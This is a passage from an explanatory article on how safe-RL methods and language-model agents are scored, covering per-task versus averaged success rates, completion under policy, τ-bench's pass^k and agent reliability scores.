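| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.09 | 79% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | −2.2 | 88% |

Among all eleven methods, CUP has the highest return, FOCOPS the highest safe reward and C-TRPO the highest safety probability. Under Wagner and colleagues' conditions, SB-TRPO has the highest safe reward and TRPO-Lagrangian the highest safety probability. SB-TRPO also has the highest return among methods with a mean cost of at most 25, so it ranks first under two quite different rules. But the 50% condition is a convention, and at 30% FOCOPS would have the highest safe reward.

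Dividing safe reward by safety probability gives the mean return of the safe episodes, about 6.5 for FOCOPS and 2.4 for SB-TRPO. FOCOPS therefore achieved more per safe episode but was safe half as often as SB-TRPO. Both returns are low compared with that of unconstrained PPO, which was about 25 on this task in OmniSafe's tests.

### One figure for several tasks

Averaging over tasks hides information in the same way as averaging over episodes. A method with safe success rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 0% on four tasks has a mean of 75%, and so does a method with 75% on each. The mean is the right figure for someone who will face the four tasks equally often and cares only about the total number of safe successes. Someone who needs the robot for one task needs the rate for that task. If 90% of the episodes involve the task on which the first method never succeeds safely, it will succeed safely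 in only 10% of them overall.

The minimum over tasks separates the two methods clearly, at 0% and 75%, but if one task has no safe solution, every method scores zero. Adding tasks can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a method tested on more tasks tends to look worse. Chance also lowers the observed minimum. If a method has a true rate of 90% on each of ten tasks and gets ten test episodes on each, there is a 52% chance that its lowest observed rate is 70% or less.

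A table with one row per task shows differences that a mean or minimum hides, and readers can weight the rows to match their own use. In Bethell and colleagues' tests, for example, PID-Lagrangian had a goal rate of 100% on both Goal tasks and 0% on both Button tasks. Its mean of 50% doesn't match its result on any of the four tasks, and its minimum of 0% leaves out its success on the Goal tasks.

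Success rates at least use the same scale on every task, unlike returns. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, CPO's safe reward was 880 on the hopper task and between −3.8 and 0.96 on the other six, so an average would depend almost entirely on the hopper result. Safety probability can be meaningfully averaged across tasks, but it needs to be read alongside a measure of success. CPO's safety probability averaged 91% over the seven tasks and SB-TRPO's averaged 83%, but CPO's safe reward was negative on five tasks, while SB-TRPO's was positive on all seven.

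### Joint measures for language-model agents

Researchers who test language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software, have adopted similar measures. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 375 tasks on business websites, with rules such as asking the user before deleting a record. Its "completion under policy" counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule, which makes it a safe success rate with a budget of zero. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% under policy.

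WebVoyager had the smallest gap between its overall completion rate (12.8%) and its completion rate under policy (10.3%). About 80% of its completions obeyed the rules, compared with about 59% for the most capable agent, which completed 34% of tasks overall and 20% under policy. Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's small gap to how rarely it got far enough for the rules to apply, not to safer behaviour.

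These figures credit an agent if any of three attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, its estimated chance of succeeding in four out of four (pass^4) is 15/70, or 21%. The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent with true success rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 0% on four tasks has a pass^4 of 75%, while one with 75% on each has 0.75⁴, or 32%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate to measure consistency. That ratio should be reported with the success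 rate, because an agent that always solves one of a hundred tasks and never solves the others gets a perfect 1.

Repeated success is meaningful only if success is well defined. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks make deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted doing nothing as the correct response. Because the empty agent does the same thing every time, its pass^k is also 38% for every k. A joint measure therefore gives credit for idleness unless the tasks require the agent to do something.

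*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against including safety in a single score. The paper tests 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and combines consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. It keeps safety separate because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

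Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with low-severity violations in 4%. The researchers also publish the violation rate and the severity separately, and those figures distinguish the two agents.
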